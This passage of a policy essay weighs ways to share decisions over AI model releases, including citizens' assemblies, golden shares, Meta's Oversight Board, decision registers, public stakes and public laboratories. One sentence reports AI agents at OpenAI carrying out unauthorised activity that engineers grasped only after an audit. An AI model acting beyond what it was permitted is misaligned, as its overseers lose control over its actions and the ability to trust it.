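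Whoever writes the question could also steer the assembly. An assembly asked "How long should defenders have this model before the public gets it?" cannot easily answer "The public should never get it". *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests using AI tools to let all citizens help set an assembly's agenda. The think tank Demos has tried something similar by simpler means in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents first said what mattered most to them about social care, and 41 of them, selected at random, then started their discussions from those priorities, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. An assembly on AI could do the same, and could also let members call their own witnesses and reject the question. Somebody would still have to sort thousands of suggestions, but companies and officials would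 find it harder to exclude an option.

### People whom nobody elected

Voters cannot remove assembly members who choose badly. Claudia Chwalisz, founder of the democracy organisation DemNext, sees this as an advantage. She argues on Denizen's podcast *Citizens Assemblies* that members who can't be re-elected have no campaigns to finance and no reason to think only as far as the next election. That makes them harder to lobby in the usual ways, but it doesn't give a citizen who disagrees with them a reason to accept their decision.

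One answer is that members must give reasons for their decisions, a duty Landemore and Tasioulas call "deliberative accountability". An assembly could publish its reasons, including those of the minority. But a duty to explain a decision doesn't give other people the power to reverse it.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont's deeper objection is that an assembly's members may well start out resembling the public but think differently from it after weeks of learning. If their decision is binding, everyone else has to defer to a view they don't share, based on reasons they haven't considered. The case for assemblies depends on members changing their minds, so better deliberation makes this problem worse. Christiano's view of equality also counts against letting an assembly decide, because everyone would have an equal chance of a seat but only the 100 members would have a vote.

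Ireland dealt with this by leaving the final decision to an elected parliament and then the voters. A country could do the same for rules about AI, though not for every model. A global assembly has no parliament or electorate above it, so it would have a stronger claim to give evidence or advice than to make binding decisions.

### Setting the rules in advance

Most of these objections are weaker if an assembly sets standing rules and leaves decisions about individual releases to others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It also argues that experts should diagnose technical incidents, and that officials should handle emergencies within limits that an assembly helped to set beforehand.

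An assembly could spend months deciding how to weigh lives saved by medical research against the risk of a deadly attack. It could do this before any company had built a model that forced the choice, and without access to secret information. It could also decide how strict filters should be, and whether deaths abroad count as much as deaths at home. A legislature could then write the answers into law, and an agency could apply them to a particular model in days or weeks. This would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which requires private verifiers to weigh benefits against catastrophic risks but doesn't specify how.

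The people who apply the assembly's rule would still have a lot of power. Suppose the assembly allowed a 1% risk of an attack. If the developer estimated the risk at 0.5% and an outside evaluator estimated it at 3%, the decision would depend on whose estimate was used. An assembly could reduce this problem by also deciding how strong the evidence must be and who has the burden of proof.

No assembly could foresee every danger, either. Anthropic's own experts had not put cyberattacks on their policy's list of threats when they built Mythos Preview. The rules would therefore need a default for unforeseen dangers, such as holding a model back until an agency had examined it. The default would matter most for open weights, because an assembly that reviewed them a year after release could only help to improve the rule for the next model, whereas it could recommend withdrawing a hosted model.

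## Could companies or public owners share the decision?

If an assembly or legislature sets rules for releases, companies still decide on each release within those rules. Other proposals would change who decides, either by giving outsiders votes inside the company or by making the public an owner.

### Votes inside the company

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests ways for AI developers to share power with people other than investors and executives. Most of its suggestions need no new law. How long such a change lasts depends on the legal document that establishes it, because whoever can amend that document can take the power back. The table lists these options, along with publicly chosen directors and votes on a company's terms.

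| Design | Legal instrument | Power it transfers | How insiders could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors chosen by a public body | Certificate of incorporation, or a statute | Votes on the board | The board and a majority of shareholder votes can amend the certificate, but not a statute |
| Votes for users | Terms of service | Approval of new terms | The company rewrites the terms |
| Extra votes for employees | A special class of shares | Influence over who sits on the board | Employees sell their shares or vote to give up the extra votes |
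| A council of experts and members of the public | A board seat or a contract | One vote on the board, or whatever the contract grants | Shareholders abolish the seat, or the company lets the contract lapse |
| A "golden share" held by an outside organisation | A special class containing one share | A veto over named decisions | A merger, if the certificate does not protect the share in one |
| A trust that owns the company | A trust agreement | Control of the board | Whoever can amend the agreement changes it |

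From 1864 the US president appointed five public directors to the board of the Union Pacific railway, which Congress had subsidised. Shareholders elected the other directors, and the five failed to stop insiders from overcharging the railway through the insiders' own construction company. A few public directors at an AI company could be outvoted in the same way, unless a release needed their consent. They would also normally owe a legal duty to the company, so they could not simply do what voters wanted.

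Employees know more about a model than most outsiders. When the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it gave its employees shares with ten times the usual votes. *Shared Code* predicts that these shares will give employees control of the board over time. But employees who own shares also gain from a profitable release. When OpenAI's staff revolted over Altman's firing in 2023, many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that his removal had put at risk. German law gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies whether or not they own shares, though a chair chosen by the shareholders can usually break a tie.

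In December 2012, Facebook asked its users to vote on new terms that would, among other things, end such votes. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reports that 589,141 of the 668,872 people who took part, or 88%, wanted to keep the old terms. The result would have bound Facebook only if more than 30% of its billion users (about 300 million people) had voted. Fewer than 1% did, and Facebook adopted the new terms. A lower threshold would have made the vote more meaningful, but a vote limited to an AI model's users would still exclude a patient who is endangered by the model but has never used it.

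A golden share is better suited to preventing a dangerous release, because its holder needs only the power to veto it. For example, the company's certificate of incorporation could forbid it to publish the weights of a model with certain capabilities unless an outside charity holding the share agreed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also holds a special share, but uses it to elect directors. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a class of shareholders gets a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. The founders therefore could not remove the golden share with their own votes alone, though they might get rid of it by merging the company into another one.

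Founders would have to accept such a veto voluntarily, and investors might refuse to fund a company that had one. *Shared Code* notes that investors pressured Etsy, an online marketplace, into giving up its plan to become a public benefit corporation. A developer could more easily adopt a golden share before it needed billions of dollars from investors who might object.

### The overseer that Meta built

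Meta's Oversight Board shows how far a company can bind itself and how it can keep control of the arrangement. The board is legally a Delaware trust, which Facebook first funded with $130 million for six years, according to Lawfare. Meta cannot take that money back. The board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023) lets the trustees remove members for misconduct, but not for their decisions about content.

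*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, reports that Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and made more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The board has had more influence than any public consultation about AI releases.

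But the charter gives the board binding power only over particular posts and penalties, not over Meta's general rules. Meta appoints the trustees and must agree to any change to the charter. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking programme and rewrote its rules on speech without consulting or warning the board, according to Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*. The board could only object afterwards that Meta had announced the changes "hastily".

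Meta also controls the board's future income. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). This year's additional contribution is $13 million, less than half of one year's funding at that rate, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites sources who say Meta may stop paying after 2028 and has been referring fewer cases. The board wants to work for other companies too, but Meta had declined to let that go ahead, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

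Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies set up bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms and binding powers. Their own board's experience suggests that irrevocable funding is not enough if the money runs out. A trust that withdraws 4% a year would need $750 million at the start to spend $30 million a year indefinitely. That is less than 0.1% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March 2026, so a leading developer could afford it.

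The body would also need power over model releases. An AI version of Meta's board might be able to order a company to restore a researcher's account but have no say over whether the company released its next model. For open weights, the body would have to act before launch. Even such a body would face Abiri's argument that court-like procedures can make the way a company uses its power more acceptable without explaining why the company should have that power.

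In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a body, funded jointly by developers, that would test AI models before release. Passing could eventually become a condition of selling them in the United States. He based the proposal on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Stanger objects that an industry that creates its own overseer also decides what that overseer may review. This is true of Meta's board but less true of FINRA, because US law requires most brokerages to join and a government agency must approve its main rules. The proposed body could restrain developers if Congress gave it similar legal backing, but the arrangement would then be closer to licensing than to self-government.

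### What a company could publish on its own

A developer could also keep all its power but make its decisions easier to challenge. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that records each important decision before anyone acts on it. Each entry would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or reverse the decision. Staff would later add the outcome. The public would see a summary that names the person who decided but not those who objected, so that junior staff could speak up safely.

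Suppose a tester warns that criminals could bypass a model's filters, an executive releases the model anyway, and a gang uses it to attack hospitals. The register would show that someone had objected before the launch and who had overruled them, so the hospitals' lawyers would know whom to question and a legislative committee whom to summon. It is unclear who gives final approval for a release at Anthropic, so even the register's first entry there would give the public new information.

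Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish two figures for each new generation of models. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope the team set in advance. If one model took 200 days to build and 60 to check, and its successor took 50 to build and 70 to check, the company could finish a third model before anyone had finished checking the second.

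The clocks would show whether checking was falling behind, but not whether a model was safe, since the length of a review does not determine its quality. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised activity in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, although they had full access to their own systems.

Each company would also publish a rule stating which checks it must finish before the next major step. Outsiders could then hold the company to that rule. If the company put the rule into the safety framework that California requires, the state could enforce it until the company amended it.

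None of this transfers power, because the company can record an objection and release the model the next day. It might also start the building clock late or define the review too narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to hold the evidence and keep the clocks, but until one exists, the public would have to trust the company's summary. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may gain if companies adopt the idea. Still, a register would cost little and reveal few technical secrets, so a company that promises accountability would find it hard to justify refusing one.

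A contract could go further by giving the supervisor power to stop a release. Developers would pay into a common fund so that none paid its own supervisor directly. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the power to stop releases take effect only once enough developers have signed, so that the first to sign would not have to hold back alone. They admit that a company facing a costly stop might withdraw from the contract, restructure or move its work to another country. They therefore regard the contract as a step towards a law.

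### The government as shareholder

A government can hold a golden share too. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government got a share that lets it veto some plant closures and other major decisions, as SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* describes. U.S. Steel's charter gives that veto to Trump personally while he is president. A similar share in an AI company could let the government veto the release of dangerous models without buying much of the company. But it would let one official stop a release without the hearings and published findings that a licensing law could require.

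OpenAI has instead discussed an ordinary 5% government stake, worth about $43 billion. Altman wanted every major US developer to contribute the same share to a public fund. Such a stake could earn the public money, but 5% of the votes would not let the public control releases. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that it would give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit an OpenAI model. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* adds that close ties to the government could shield OpenAI from regulation and draw taxpayers into paying for a future rescue.

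Bernie Sanders has proposed much more public control. His bill, introduced in June 2026, would make AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales hand over half their equity to a public fund. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would vote on whether to confirm them. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), the commission would appoint company directors in proportion to the fund's stake. These directors would have to put goals such as public safety and workers' welfare ahead of the company's profits.

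The fund would receive the same mix of shares that investors already hold, including shares with extra votes. A founder with 60% of the votes would then have about 30%. If a release needed a majority of the board, public directors with half the seats could block it but not approve one on their own. In most companies, though, managers approve releases, so the board would first have to take over that decision. Founders could not undo the arrangement by amending a company's charter, because the bill would override the charter, but a later Congress could repeal the law.

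The same fund would pay Americans a yearly dividend of 5% of its value, or about $1,000 each. If holding back models reduced the fund's value by 10%, each person would eventually lose about $100 a year. The commissioners' legal duties would push them towards caution, but the politicians who choose them would hear from voters whose payments had fallen.

In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) defends public shareholding by citing pension funds and the sovereign wealth funds of Norway and Alaska. These are good precedents for sharing profits but weak ones for controlling a company. Norway's fund, for example, generally may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares.

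Free-market critics worry about what governments do with larger stakes. The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that government ownership of technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and cronyism. People who want slower releases may not mind some stagnation, but cronyism is a more serious objection because a government that owned half of each major developer could reward the ones that pleased it.

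### Public and international laboratories

Governments could also build models themselves. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters. The programme behind it had about 20 million Swiss francs in public funding and time on a publicly owned supercomputer. Apertus was much less capable than the leading models. The institutions published its weights without a vote by parliament or the public, so a public laboratory can be as free as a private one to decide on a release, unless the law that creates it specifies who must approve.

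A frontier laboratory would cost far more. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a European-led "CERN for AI" would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote on its council, regardless of how much it contributes. An AI laboratory with the same rule would give Slovakia as much say as Germany, but a patient in Kenya would be represented only if Kenya joined.

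Stanger would rather have public libraries and other civic institutions run small AI systems under local rules. She estimates that 100 to 150 institutions could start for $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and that a full national network would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five. These systems would give people an alternative to the big companies' chatbots without putting the government in charge. But they would not stop a private developer from releasing a model that can attack hospitals.

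A public frontier laboratory would not, by itself, reduce the risk that some developer wrongly releases a harmful model. If five private developers each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 41%. Adding an equally careful public laboratory would raise it to about 47%. The laboratory could still help by training experts who understood frontier models and did not work for the companies. A regulator could hire them to check what private developers told it.

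A public laboratory could directly restrain other developers only by replacing them. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would build the most advanced AI, while its member countries banned everyone else from doing so. This would end the race among developers inside those countries, but everyone would depend on the judgement of one laboratory and the governments that controlled it.

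A government already commands police and soldiers, so giving it control of the most capable AI could remove an important check on its power. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and take the dispute to court. Managers of a state-owned developer would find both much harder if the officials setting the terms could also dismiss them. Joint ownership by several countries would reduce this danger, since no single government could give the orders, but it would not protect citizens from a demand that all the member governments supported.

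A public owner may also be a poor judge of its own projects. From the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics argued that its enthusiasm for the industry made it less attentive to safety, and in 1974 Congress moved licensing to a separate agency. A public AI developer would also need a separate regulator, one that could stop its releases as well as those of private companies.
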